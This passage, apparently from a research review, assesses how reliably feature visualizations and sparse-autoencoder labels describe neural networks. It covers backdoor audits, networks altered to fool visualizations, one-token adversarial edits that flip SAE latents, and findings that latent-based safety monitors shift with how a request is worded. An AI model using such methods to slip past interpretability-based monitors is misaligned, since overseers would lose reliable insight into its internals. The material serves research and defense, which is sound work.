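The ten networks in the top three rows mostly have noticeably lower accuracy than normal, so an auditor could find most of them without a visualization. Caricatures detected half of the other 14. Detecting that a network is abnormal also doesn't identify what is wrong with it. Caricatures detected every backdoor, but in most layers the caricatures of images with the trigger did not reliably stand out from those of ordinary images. For the missing classes, the caricatures did little better than chance in any layer.

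Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy. Real networks differ in much more than their random seeds, and half of the backdoors involved tampering with 30% to 50% of the training images. Failing the tests is therefore fairly strong evidence that a method lacks sensitivity, while passing them is weaker evidence that it is sensitive. But the result concerns whole networks rather than the labels of individual features, and a method can miss an anomaly without showing anything false. A network trained without images of backpacks may have almost the same features as one trained with them, because most features serve many classes. Its caricatures could be accurate without revealing that the class was missing.

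### Which label is wrong

In the fooling circuit, the altered unit responds to feathers in photographs and to donuts in synthetic images produced by a search, so an accurate label has to include both. A photograph of a donut hardly activates the unit, but on synthetic images the unit copies the donut detector exactly. It is therefore only half right to call the label from photographs true and the one from the visualization fake.

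The evidence for the penguin label is weaker. The feature separates assault rifles from other photographs perfectly, but its AUROC for penguins is 0.62, so knowing that a photograph shows a penguin tells you only a little about the feature's activation. The penguin may not even be the feature's strongest input, since Gradient Slingshots leads the search to a particular local maximum whether or not it is the highest. Comparing the optimized image's activation with those of the top photographs would settle that point.

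The photographs are the misleading evidence for the goldfish channels. The label "goldfish" correctly describes the top of the list but poorly describes the rest of the range, where most photographs have kept their order. The old optimized image is probably a better guide to how such a channel responds to a typical photograph.

ProxPulse can also change the feature itself. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the channels' rankings of photographs before and after the alteration had a correlation of 0.746. The channels therefore still responded to most photographs much as before, and labels based on the new pictures would be wrong for most of the range. In the layer before it, the correlation was −0.276, so only about 36% of pairs of photographs kept their order. Nanfack and colleagues take this as a sign that the channels' behavior has probably changed. If so, the labels researchers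 wrote for those channels before the alteration no longer describe them, even though the network classifies photographs almost as well as before.

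## One-token edits that change which latents are active

In work presented in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Li and colleagues tested unmodified public language models and SAEs, changing only the text, one token at a time. They conclude that a tiny edit can make an SAE's latents misrepresent a text while barely changing its meaning or the model's own representation of it. The evidence that one token can change which latents are active is strong. It is much less certain that the meaning stays the same, because they judge that mainly by counting changed tokens.

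### Four goals for an edit

Li and colleagues imagine an ideal list of the concepts in every text. An SAE can disagree with this list because texts with nearly the same concepts activate very different latents, or because unrelated texts activate similar ones. To look for such cases, they give the search one of four goals:

| | All active latents | One latent |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | Make the active latents as different as possible from those of the original text | Switch on a latent that is among the least active on the original text |
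| Chosen target | Make the active latents resemble those of an unrelated text | Switch on a latent that is active on the unrelated text but not on the original |

For a single latent, success means that the latent switches on or off. For the whole set, they measure overlap. With $I_k(z)$ for the $k$ most active latents in the list $z$, the overlap between two texts is

$$\frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k},$$

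where $k$ is the number of latents active on the target text. Suppose a sports headline activates 50 latents, and 14 of them are among the 50 most active on a business headline. The overlap is 14/50, or 28%. If an edit to the business headline raises the number to 31, the overlap is 62%.

For a text of $n$ tokens, Li and colleagues run $n + 1$ separate searches, one to replace each token and one to add a token at the end, and average the results. An attacker who could choose the best position would therefore do better than the averages they report. Because overlap changes in jumps, it gives GCG no useful gradient, so they use the gradient of a smoother measure, the cosine similarity between the latents' values before the SAE sets most of them to zero. They then choose among the candidate tokens by the actual overlap.

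Li and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of about 16,000 to 131,000 latents. The Llama SAEs use TopK, and the Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. The texts came in contrasting pairs: harmful and harmless requests, business and sports headlines, favorable and unfavorable film reviews, and sentences about art and about science. For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, they chose 200 pairs with an initial overlap below 30% (35% for the smallest model).

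They added "The previous sentence is about" to the end of each text and recorded the latents at the last token, "about". An edit can therefore affect those latents only through the information the model carries forward from the sentence to that token.

### What one token changed

A single token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. When the goal was any change at all, the overlap with the original text fell from 100% to roughly 20–30%. These figures come from one layer of Gemma 2 9B and the harmful requests, but the other models and datasets gave similar results. Three of the more successful edits were:

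| Original text | Edit | Unrelated target | Overlap with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Federated sales decline in August" | "sales" to "defenses" | "Legendary double for El Guerrouj" | 27.1% to 61.3% |
| A request for a tutorial on insider trading | "commit" to "Ethereum" | "How do traditional analog watches work" | 28.7% to 57.9% |
| A review praising a "subtle and well-crafted" thriller | An opening bracket to "atividade" | "and the lesson, in the end, is nothing new" | 29.2% to 67.3% |

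Li and colleagues could individually switch over 60% of the latents they selected. Switching latents off was easiest, with a success rate of about 90%. It also worked on latents with clear labels, such as one that responds to words like "hurled" and "fled". This latent stopped activating on "hurled" when a search changed "stabbed several times", earlier in the sentence, to "stabbed Mesozoic times". The edit makes no sense, but the word "hurled" is still there, so this is a false negative.

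The search consistently failed to activate the latents that were least active on the original text. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these are dead, meaning that no input activates them. Latents chosen because they are active on the target text can't be dead, which helps explain why the search did better on them.

The edits also worked in other layers. In deeper layers, imitating a target was harder but disrupting the original set of active latents was easier. Edits optimized on one model had a weaker but noticeable effect on others. Li and colleagues ran everything on a single graphics processor and expect longer searches to do better.

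### The controls

If an edit changed how the model represents a whole sentence, the latents should change too. Li and colleagues checked for this with linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept directly from the model's activations. They trained one probe per dataset to detect harmful requests, business news, favorable reviews or texts about art. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 edited texts, the share in which the probe missed the concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in most cases by less than two.

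Li and colleagues also read the model's own continuations of "The previous sentence is about", and the inserted tokens rarely appeared in them. This evidence is useful because it comes from the same position as the latents, but it is informal, and a summary can leave things out, just as a person summarizing a headline would probably ignore one odd word in it.

In a third check, GPT-4.1-mini made 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The overlap with the original text's most active latents fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE, so an ordinary change of wording replaced about 30% of them without any search. This may be the paper's best evidence that the set of active latents can change even when the meaning doesn't, although some latents respond to particular words and should change with them.

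Replacing a token with a synonym didn't switch any of the selected latents on or off. This differs from the optimized edits for latents that were highly active on the original text, which those edits often switched off. We learn little about the least active latents, because optimized edits couldn't switch those on either. The synonym test also left out the latents chosen for their activity on a target text, where the search had worked. A random unrelated word would be a closer comparison than a synonym, since it disrupts the sentence as much as an optimized token does without being selected for its effect on the latents.

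### Does a small edit keep the meaning?

To justify the one-token limit, Li and colleagues assume that edit distance tracks meaning. Edit distance, $d_x$, is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. With $d_c$ for the difference in concepts between two texts, the assumption is that

$$L_1\, d_x \le d_c \le L_2\, d_x$$

for two positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ and every pair of texts.

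This guarantees little. Suppose two unrelated texts differ in concepts by 1. If a paraphrase replaces ten tokens and changes the meaning by 0.1, then $L_1$ can be at most 0.01. If inserting "not" changes the meaning by 0.5, then $L_2$ must be at least 0.5. A one-token edit can then change the meaning by anything from 0.01 to 0.5.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, controlled directly for meaning when comparing active latents. Serbian has two alphabets, so the same sentence can be written in two forms that share hardly any tokens. Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma 3 27B in English, Russian and both Serbian alphabets, along with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. Karne measured overlap with Jaccard similarity $J$, the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on either. For two sets of equal size, the overlap measure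 used by Li and colleagues equals $2J/(1+J)$.

| Pair of texts | Jaccard similarity | Approximate overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The same Serbian sentence in two alphabets | 0.73 | 84% |
| An English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| Unrelated English and Russian sentences | 0.13 | 23% |

Changing nearly every token can therefore leave most of the active latents in place. After a successful edit in Li and colleagues' experiments, a business headline shares about as many latents with an unrelated sports headline as an English sentence shares with its Russian paraphrase. This comparison is rough because the models, SAEs and token positions differ.

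Li and colleagues defend edit distance as a local approximation, arguing that small changes to a text typically shift its meaning only slightly. This is reasonable for a typical edit, but their search goes through the vocabulary for the token that best activates the latents of, say, a sports headline. A word with a sporting sense is an obvious candidate, and it could shift the meaning more than a typical edit would.

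The edit that produced "Federated defenses decline in August" may have introduced the labelled concept. It turned a business headline about sales into an odd sentence that could be about sports teams or armies. El Guerrouj is a runner, and a latent labelled "sport" could correctly activate on the edited headline. Changing "bounce" to "estate" in a headline about Google shares moved another latent from rank 9,715 to rank 9. The target headline was about team owners seeking a ballpark deal. If the latent responds to property, "estate" is a good reason for it to activate. Li and colleagues identify the latent only by its number, 2109, so the example doesn't show whether it does.

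Other edits look more like false positives. Changing "better than he is" to "better computer he is" in praise of the actor Alan Arkin moved a latent from rank 8,351 to rank 15. The target was a review that calls a film an "arthritic attempt at directing", which has no obvious connection with computers. However, the edit also breaks up the praise, so a latent for unfavorable reviews might reasonably activate.

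### Checking one latent at a time

The probes can't distinguish between these readings. A probe for business news tests whether a headline is still about business, but the headline can be about business and also have gained a sporting sense. Detecting the new sense would require running a probe for sport on the edited headline.

A probe's output can stay the same while the model's activations change. Suppose a layer has two units, the probe reads only the first, and a latent reads only the second with a threshold of 1. If an edit changes the activations from (5, 0) to (5, 4), the probe's output stays at 5 while the latent goes from 0 to 3. A latent's activation depends only on the layer's activations, so any edit that changes which latents are active must also change the layer's activations. A small change may be enough if a latent was already close to its threshold. But latent 2109 rose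 past more than 9,700 others into the top ten, which looks like a substantial change in the direction that the latent reads.

To find out whether a newly active latent is wrong for the edited text, a researcher would need to know what the latent normally responds to and ask people whether the text contains it. A design by Tian and colleagues could be adapted for this. Their judges saw several texts that activate a latent and rated how closely a new text resembled them, without knowing whether the new text activated the same latent or came from a random other one. They rated 96% of the texts from the same latent as closely related or indistinguishable, and none of the random ones, so people can make this judgment reliably.

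Tian and colleagues used the design for texts that fail to activate a latent. To look for false positives, the new text would be an edited sentence that does activate it, and the same sentence before the edit would serve as a further control. A probe for the latent's concept would then help to locate the error:

| Do people find the concept in the edited text? | Does a probe find it in the model's activations? | Likely explanation |
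|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | The latent is right about the text |
| No | Yes | A false positive, but the model itself represents the concept |
| No | No | A false positive that probably comes from the SAE |

In the middle row, the latent accurately reflects the model's internal state, though not the text. That might be enough for someone who only wants to study the model's internal state. The probe would also need testing on edited texts, since an optimized token could cause the same error in the probe as in the latent.

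The judges would also need examples of each latent activating at the end of an added instruction, where Li and colleagues recorded it. People usually label latents from ordinary text, and a latent that responds to a topic there may do something slightly different where the model is about to name the topic.

### Rewording without a search

Later papers have mostly cited these results as a sign of fragility rather than repeating the attacks. In the closest follow-up, *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) made ordinary changes to 1,000 prompts and measured the effects in 27 SAEs from eight language models. They added irrelevant context, reformatted the prompt, or made small edits to words and punctuation, then looked for latents that changed in the same direction across several versions of a prompt. In all 27 SAEs, context and formatting caused larger recurring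 changes than small edits did.

This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. Small edits can have little effect on average even if a search can find one with a large effect, and a change that occurs with only one token wouldn't count as recurring. Added context has the same problem as "defenses", because an irrelevant sentence introduces its own concepts, and some latents should respond to them.

Mei and Ma also tested whether the changes affect a safety classifier that takes the latents as input. In Gemma 3 4B, the latents with recurring changes moved the classifier's score about 11 times as much as other latents with similar classifier weights. A monitor built on latents can therefore be sensitive to how someone presents a request, even when that person isn't attacking it.

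Karne tested the labels themselves, using latents that activate on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels describe content rather than language or form. These latents failed to activate on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. They also failed up to 1.35 times as often on Serbian in Cyrillic as on the identical sentence in Latin letters. Translators and native speakers established that the meaning was the same, so these are false negatives regardless of edit distance.

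### Training SAEs to be more stable

In a TopK SAE, rewording a text can make a latent inactive because other latents overtake it, even if its own score hardly changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often latents in GPT-2 stay active when a text is paraphrased. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. One latent fell from rank 128, the lowest active rank, to rank 155. Many of the latents that disappear after a synonym swap may be similarly close to the cutoff, since the overlap measure counts a barely active latent as much as the strongest one.

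Rare latents are affected most. When Huang, Jiang and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the share of rare latents that stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, although the SAE's reconstructions became more accurate. They then added a training penalty for any latent that is active on a text but whose score on the paraphrase is too low relative to the latents just below the cutoff. On new texts, this raised the share of rare latents that stayed active from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The penalty helped slightly in a small Qwen model and not at all in Gemma 2 9B, where fewer latents score close to the cutoff.

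In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) address absorption, where a general latent, such as one for words starting with S, stops activating on some of those words because a narrower latent activates on them instead. During training they replaced a random 30% of tokens with "...", which breaks up words that usually occur together. With about 20 active latents per token, the score for avoiding absorption rose from 90.8 to 94.6 in Gemma 2 2B and from 86.1 to 88.5 in a small Pythia model. The benefit shrank with more active latents, and at about 80 and 160, masking slightly lowered the Gemma score. Classifiers trained on the latents also did slightly better on unfamiliar datasets.

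Neither team tested its SAEs on optimized edits, and the protection is probably limited. Both methods mainly reduce false negatives by helping latents stay active when they should. A latent that jumps from rank 9,715 to rank 9 is instead a false positive, and not a borderline one. In vision networks, Feather and colleagues found that training with random changes did not have the benefits of training with changes chosen to fool the network. The same may be true of random masking, in which case an SAE would need optimized edits in its training data.

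In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) found that passing a model's activations through an SAE makes optimized jailbreak prompts less effective. This finding is about the model's answers, not whether the latents fit their labels.

### Small changes to images

Images avoid much of the difficulty about meaning, because a person can see that an object is still the same after a tiny change to the pixels. Stevinson and colleagues ran a preliminary test with CLIP, using public SAEs with 49,152 latents. They made 10,000 pairs of images, each consisting of an original that the model classified correctly and a slightly altered copy that it misclassified. They then replaced the activations in one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model continue from there:

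| Images | Accuracy without SAE | With SAE in layer 2, 5 or 8 | With SAE in layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99% | 86% |
| Altered to cause an error | 0% | 1–2% | 11% |
| Random noise added | 98% | 98% | 85% |

The SAE's reconstruction depends only on the latents, so the SAE would have removed the attack if the altered image had the same latent activations as the original. It mostly failed to remove it, which suggests that the latents carry much of the attack's effect, although a person would notice no change in the picture. Stevinson and colleagues did not match individual latents to labels, so the result applies to the latents as a group and doesn't show that, for example, a "wheel" latent activated on a picture without wheels.

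Labels for vision latents can also be wrong because they describe the part of an image where a latent is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that this part often doesn't cause the activation, because a vision transformer mixes information from the whole image. A latent that seemed to respond to an open mouth also required eyes and a nose. The "Mesozoic" edit similarly changed a word well before the one on which the latent had been active.

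Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several measures of how interpretable a vision SAE is and found that they did not correlate with one another. A good score on one of them is therefore little reason to expect the SAE's latents to still match their labels when an image changes.

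## Prompts optimized to maximize a latent

Li and colleagues changed only one token in each text. A search that can rewrite the whole prompt has many more ways to activate a latent, and its score doesn't reward the labelled concept. If unrelated tokens could activate the latent more strongly than the concept does, such a search should tend to find them. But when people rated prompts from searches like this, the prompts with the highest activations mostly showed the concept, even when they were gibberish.

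### Trading activation for readable text

Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) in 2024 to find prompts that people can read, which GCG rarely does. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, EPO maximizes

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $f(t)$ is the activation and $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The average of the $-\log p$ terms is the prompt's cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. For 12-token excerpts of the Pile, a large collection of text, it averages 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1.

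The best penalty weight $\lambda$ varies from neuron to neuron, so EPO works on eight prompts at once, with weights from 0.1 to 10. In each round it swaps single tokens in every prompt as GCG does, pools all the variants, and keeps the best one for each weight. The result is a trade-off curve that runs from readable prompts to gibberish with higher activation. Three of the prompts for a neuron in layer 12 of Pythia-12B show how the weight decides between them:

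| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "KESTON has not escaped entirely un" | 4.61 | 4.05 | 4.21 | 2.59 | **0.56** |
| "TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un" | 6.00 | 6.46 | 5.35 | **2.77** | −0.46 |
| "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un" | 6.78 | 9.59 | **5.82** | 1.99 | −2.81 |

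All three prompts contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end with "un", which suggests that these tokens affect the neuron's activation. The prompts may also share them because EPO derives its prompts from one another.

Thompson and colleagues took a neuron that responds to phrases like "for example" and compared EPO's prompts with 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to that of ordinary text, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than anything in the dataset. They included the misspelling "exmaple" and the Spanish "ejemplo", and some combined several phrases, as in "example f.ie." Some would be very unlikely to turn up in a dataset search, but all of them extend the neuron's label rather than contradict it.

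A neuron in layer 3 was harder to label. Thompson and colleagues couldn't find one description that fit all of its strongest prompts, which contained words for components (such as "subsystem"), numbered list items, or the word "depending". EPO is also unreliable. In 60 runs on the example-phrase neuron, the highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

In *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied a modified version of EPO to SAE latents of GPT-2 Small and the original Gemma 2B. Most of the optimized prompts resembled the text they expected from the top dataset examples. They had interpreted one latent as meaning that something is prohibited, but its prompts were mostly about meetings, so they concluded that their first interpretation was wrong.

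One of the strongest prompts for a latent that responds to repeated tokens contained an apparent artifact, the fragment "shenan", which didn't repeat. Shabalin and colleagues scored prompts by how well the model's activations matched the latent's decoder direction, but the latent's activation depends on its encoder direction. They suspect that the search picked "shenan" because the decoder direction strongly promotes that token in the model's output. A search can therefore find text that raises its score without activating the latent.

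### Fluent prompts for 205 latents

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, built a benchmark that includes 205 hand-picked latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose latents that differ in three ways:

- **Density** is the share of tokens that activate the latent.
- **Vocabulary diversity** is the range of tokens that activate it, from a single word to many related ones.
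- **Locality** describes whether the activation is concentrated on one token or spread over a longer passage, as with a latent for French text.

Each property has three levels, which gives 27 combinations, and the benchmark has at least two latents for each combination. Graham and colleagues left out latents that activate on more than 2% of tokens or fewer than 0.001%.

They counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because text below that range often repeats a word and text above it is clearly not fluent. On 80 examples from another task in the benchmark, cross-entropy closely matched people's fluency ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The limit of 9 is still generous, since the second prompt in the table above would pass easily.

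Besides EPO and GCG, they tested two extensions of EPO that can change several tokens at once. EPO-Assist has GPT-4o write new variants of the current prompts every 50 rounds. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has a second language model rewrite most of the others. GPT-4o also competed on its own, using the latent's label and top dataset examples. The detailed results cover 102 Gemma latents:

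| Method | Latents on which it beat the dataset examples |
|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% |
| EPO | 96% |
| EPO-Assist | 95% |
| GCG | 69% |
| GPT-4o alone | 17% |

The fluency limit applied to the dataset examples too, so an optimized prompt that beats them doesn't always beat the highest activation in the dataset. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Graham and colleagues divided each activation by the dataset maximum and report averages of 3.1 to 3.8 for the three versions of EPO. But one dataset example scores 35, when none should score above 1, so some of the maxima must come from a different measurement. The percentages are more reliable because they compare methods on the same latent.

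EPO's two extensions gained most on latents with a diverse vocabulary. A prompt for such a latent can combine several words that activate it, whereas there is less to combine for a latent that responds to one word.

Two cases show how the search can improve a label. The top dataset examples for one latent suggested that it responds mainly to recent celebrities, but EPO found prompts with famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. Another latent mostly activates on the number "1", but its automatic label misled GPT-4o. The EPO methods did not use the label and found prompts that activated the latent strongly.

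Graham and colleagues make a related point about lexical shortcuts, where a search raises the activation with a particular word instead of the intended meaning. A shortcut would be cheating in other tasks, but here it can show that a latent responds to a word more than to a concept. They inspected prompts by hand to separate informative shortcuts from meaningless artifacts, but didn't measure how often a prompt contained the labelled concept.

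### A stronger search without a fluency limit

A fluency limit could exclude prompts that activate a latent without the labelled concept, since these might well be gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues compared methods by activation alone, on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They drew 81 latents per layer from all 27 combinations of the same three properties Graham and colleagues used, but calculated those properties from activation statistics.

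They report the activation ratio together with the prompt's rank against the top 15 dataset examples. Rank 1 means its activation is higher than all 15, and rank 16 means it is higher than none. A prompt can have a high ratio but a poor rank. If the top 15 activations run from 10.0 down to 9.5, a prompt that reaches 9.4 has a ratio of 0.94 but a rank of 16. Both measures also depend on the dataset, because a larger one may contain a stronger example, which would lower the ratio.

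ADAPT, the method of Cardoso and colleagues, first grows prompts from single tokens by adding tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, and keeps the prompts that activate the latent most. It can insert tokens in the middle as well as at the end because they measure the activation at the last token. For a latent that responds only to "foo", a search that could only append would end up with "foo foo foo" and never improve the words before the final "foo".

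ADAPT then runs 25 rounds of token swaps. About half the rounds take replacements from GCG's gradient shortlist, and the rest take them from the language model's predictions. It keeps ten prompts in three groups and reserves places for each group, so that slight variations of one early success don't displace all the other prompts. Its fluency penalty grows only in later rounds.

ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST, which builds prompts by appending likely tokens, on 84.0%. GCG did better on the remaining 29.6%, so ADAPT did not find the strongest prompt for at least those latents.

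GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents in Cardoso and colleagues' study, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92.4% in *ContextBench*. The two results are compatible because the studies tested GCG differently. In *ContextBench*, Graham and colleagues ran GCG on one prompt at a time and discarded most of its prompts as not fluent enough. Cardoso and colleagues counted every prompt and gave GCG six independent attempts.

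### What people recognized in the prompts

Cardoso and colleagues had three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judge prompts for 60 latents. Fifty came from a sample weighted toward latents that are hard to activate, and the other ten had activation ratios above 1. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation, the top dataset examples and three prompts in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty, and one from ADAPT. They also saw the model's three most likely next tokens, because some latents respond to what the model is about to write. They rated each prompt from 1 to 5:

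1. There is no discernible pattern.
2. The prompt is in the right general area of meaning, but is otherwise uninterpretable.
3. The pattern is understandable with the examples at hand, but not from the prompt alone.
4. The pattern is clearly present but differs from the examples, for instance in language.
5. The pattern is obvious and closely matches the examples.

GCG prompts with higher activation received higher ratings (correlation 0.645). The great majority of prompts with a ratio above 1 were interpretable, although GCG's objective does not reward readable text. Adding a fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than GCG's, with or without the penalty.

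A prompt can show a concept clearly without making sense. In a separate demonstration, Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT to activate two latents at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets. The resulting prompt, "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the", refers to both the Marvel character Tony Stark and a magnet, though it isn't a sentence.

This is evidence against the view that optimization mainly finds unrelated triggers. Only a small share of the vocabulary relates to magnets, so a search that ignores meaning would rarely include "magnet" unless the word activated the latent unusually well. If interference from unrelated features could easily add up to more than the concept contributes, the strongest prompts should have received low ratings. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that maximizing activation recovers meaningful patterns "rather than exploiting artifacts".

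Text may also be less vulnerable than images because tokens can't change by imperceptible amounts as pixels can, and a ten-token prompt leaves little room for a hidden trigger. No one has tested this explanation directly.

### Weak activations and failed searches

The link between activation and ratings is much less clear below the dataset maximum, where most of a latent's ordinary activations fall. Cardoso and colleagues expect interference to matter most in this range, because it takes less unrelated overlap to produce a weak activation.

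A failed search can therefore still produce a false positive. Suppose a latent's highest activation in the dataset is 10, and GCG gets stuck on a prompt that reaches only 4 and doesn't contain the concept. The search failed to find the maximum, but if the latent counts as active above 1, the prompt still activates it without the concept. The example-phrase neuron in Pythia-12B behaves this way, with many unrelated prompts activating it weakly.

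The correlation is also a rough estimate. If each latent counts as one data point, a correlation of 0.645 across 60 latents has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.77. The ten latents added for their high ratios may have raised the correlation, since a wider range of activations tends to strengthen it. Krippendorff's alpha for the raters was 0.650, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

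The raters also knew what to look for, and someone who has just read about magnets may find magnets in a jumble of word fragments. The study describes no check for this, such as occasionally showing the raters a prompt built for a different latent to measure how often they found patterns that weren't there.

The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, because the patterns behind some latents are hard to infer. This is sensible for comparing search methods but a weakness for testing labels, because careful explanations may fit better than the automatic ones that most people use. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the difference. Texts written from one latent's label, "third-person singular verbs", didn't activate it at all. The latent actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, and two texts written from the corrected label exceeded the highest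 activation on record. But a rater with the old label could still have recognized the pattern in a prompt containing "Hates", since "hates" is a third-person singular verb, so recognizing a concept in a strongly activating prompt doesn't show that the label is narrow enough.

The most important limit is that the search maximizes activation, so it can miss false positives that activate the latent less strongly. Suppose the best natural example reaches 10, a gibberish prompt with the concept reaches 14, and a gibberish prompt without it reaches 12. A perfect search returns the prompt that reaches 14, and the raters recognize the concept. They never see the prompt that reaches 12, which is a false positive with an activation ratio of 1.2.

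### Text from a trained generator

A newer method trains a language model to write activating text, so it doesn't have to search from scratch for each latent. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trains a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction as input and write text whose activations point the same way. The copy first learned from ordinary text, including excerpts that strongly activate SAE latents. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the copy for how closely the original model's activations on the copy's text matched the direction.

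The generator does well when the concept is known in advance. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built directions for 334 concepts by subtracting the average activations of 48 texts without the concept from those of 48 texts with it. They then showed eight generated texts to another language model and asked it to choose the concept from ten descriptions. This judge chose correctly for 95.8% of the concepts, compared with 61.4% when it saw the best matches from a 10-million-token corpus. It never chose the target concept when it saw texts written for a different one.

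That design avoids two weaknesses of the rating study, because nobody had to infer the concept from activations and the mismatched texts served as a control. But a direction built from a concept is more likely to match that concept than an SAE latent is to match its label. The generator's training on natural text may also keep it from writing gibberish that could contain an unrelated trigger.

The results for SAE latents were more mixed. With eight texts per latent, the generator activated 89% of 512 latents and exceeded the highest activation in the corpus for 31%. Even with 64 texts per latent, it never activated 6.5%. It failed on 29% of latents related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of those for topics, perhaps because a direction alone contains too little information about the layout such a latent needs.

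Labels written from the generated texts were also too narrow. They fitted 38% of other excerpts that activate the latent, compared with 71% for labels written from corpus excerpts. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the generated texts, since the training rewards only the single best-matching text. The strongest texts can therefore be correct examples of the concept but cover only part of what activates the latent. The researchers also warn that close alignment with a direction doesn't guarantee a correct account of its meaning.

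### Maximizing activation without the concept

A direct test would look for the strongest prompt that lacks the concept. The search could maximize

$$J(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,H(t) - \mu\,c(t),$$

where $H(t)$ is the prompt's cross-entropy, $c(t)$ is a judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the prompt is to contain the labelled concept, and $\mu$ is large. The fluency term is optional. The judge could be a classifier or another language model, and it wouldn't need a gradient, because GCG makes its final choice by scoring real candidates.

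The researchers would have to fix the label before the search, or they could adjust it afterwards to fit whatever turned up. They would also need a second search with a penalty for some unrelated concept, since any restriction may make the search less effective. With made-up activations for two latents whose best natural examples both reach 10, the results might look like this:

| Search | Latent A | Latent B |
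|---|---|---|
| No concept penalty | 14 | 14 |
| Penalty for an unrelated concept | 13 | 13 |
| Penalty for the labelled concept | 3 | 12 |

Latent B has a strong trigger that doesn't involve its label. Latent A seems to need its concept for strong activation, although the search may have missed a trigger. The mislabelled latent that activates on "1" would be a useful check of the method. Penalizing its misleading label should barely lower the activation, and if the activation dropped substantially, the search would be too weak to trust.

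People would have to check the final prompts for the concept without knowing which search produced them. Otherwise, the search could exploit the judge's mistakes and return a prompt where the judge misses a concept that is obvious to a person.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment for SAE latents, though some work comes close. Ma, Liang and colleagues had a language model write counterexamples to proposed explanations, but they didn't search for the highest activation. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that tests a label on positive, negative, borderline and adversarial texts, measures the real activations and revises the label, by default up to three times. This system also checks written examples instead of maximizing the activation. In one task, EPO often inserted the word it was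 meant to elicit, so Graham and colleagues suggest discarding every candidate that contains that word or others on a short list.

Thompson and colleagues had already used such a filter, though for a model's output rather than a latent. They searched for prompts that make Pythia-12B predict "dog" as the next word, and rejected any prompt containing the letters "dog" because the search otherwise often just repeated the word. One of the prompts they found began "canine not running". This prompt still refers to dogs, so the penalty would have to apply to meaning rather than to particular words.

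## Counterexamples written in ordinary language

If a feature activates on a Wikipedia sentence or a paragraph about packing plates that lacks the labelled concept, a defender of the label can't dismiss the example as text the label never had to cover. They can dismiss an optimized input like "times aanki Stark magnet" that way, because nobody writes such text. Readable text also makes it easier to judge whether a concrete concept, such as a day of the week, is present. People can still disagree about whether an abstract concept such as "reasoning" is present, even when every sentence is clear.

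### One neuron, three labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. The sentences from the question website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Each set suggests a clear label that doesn't fit the other two.

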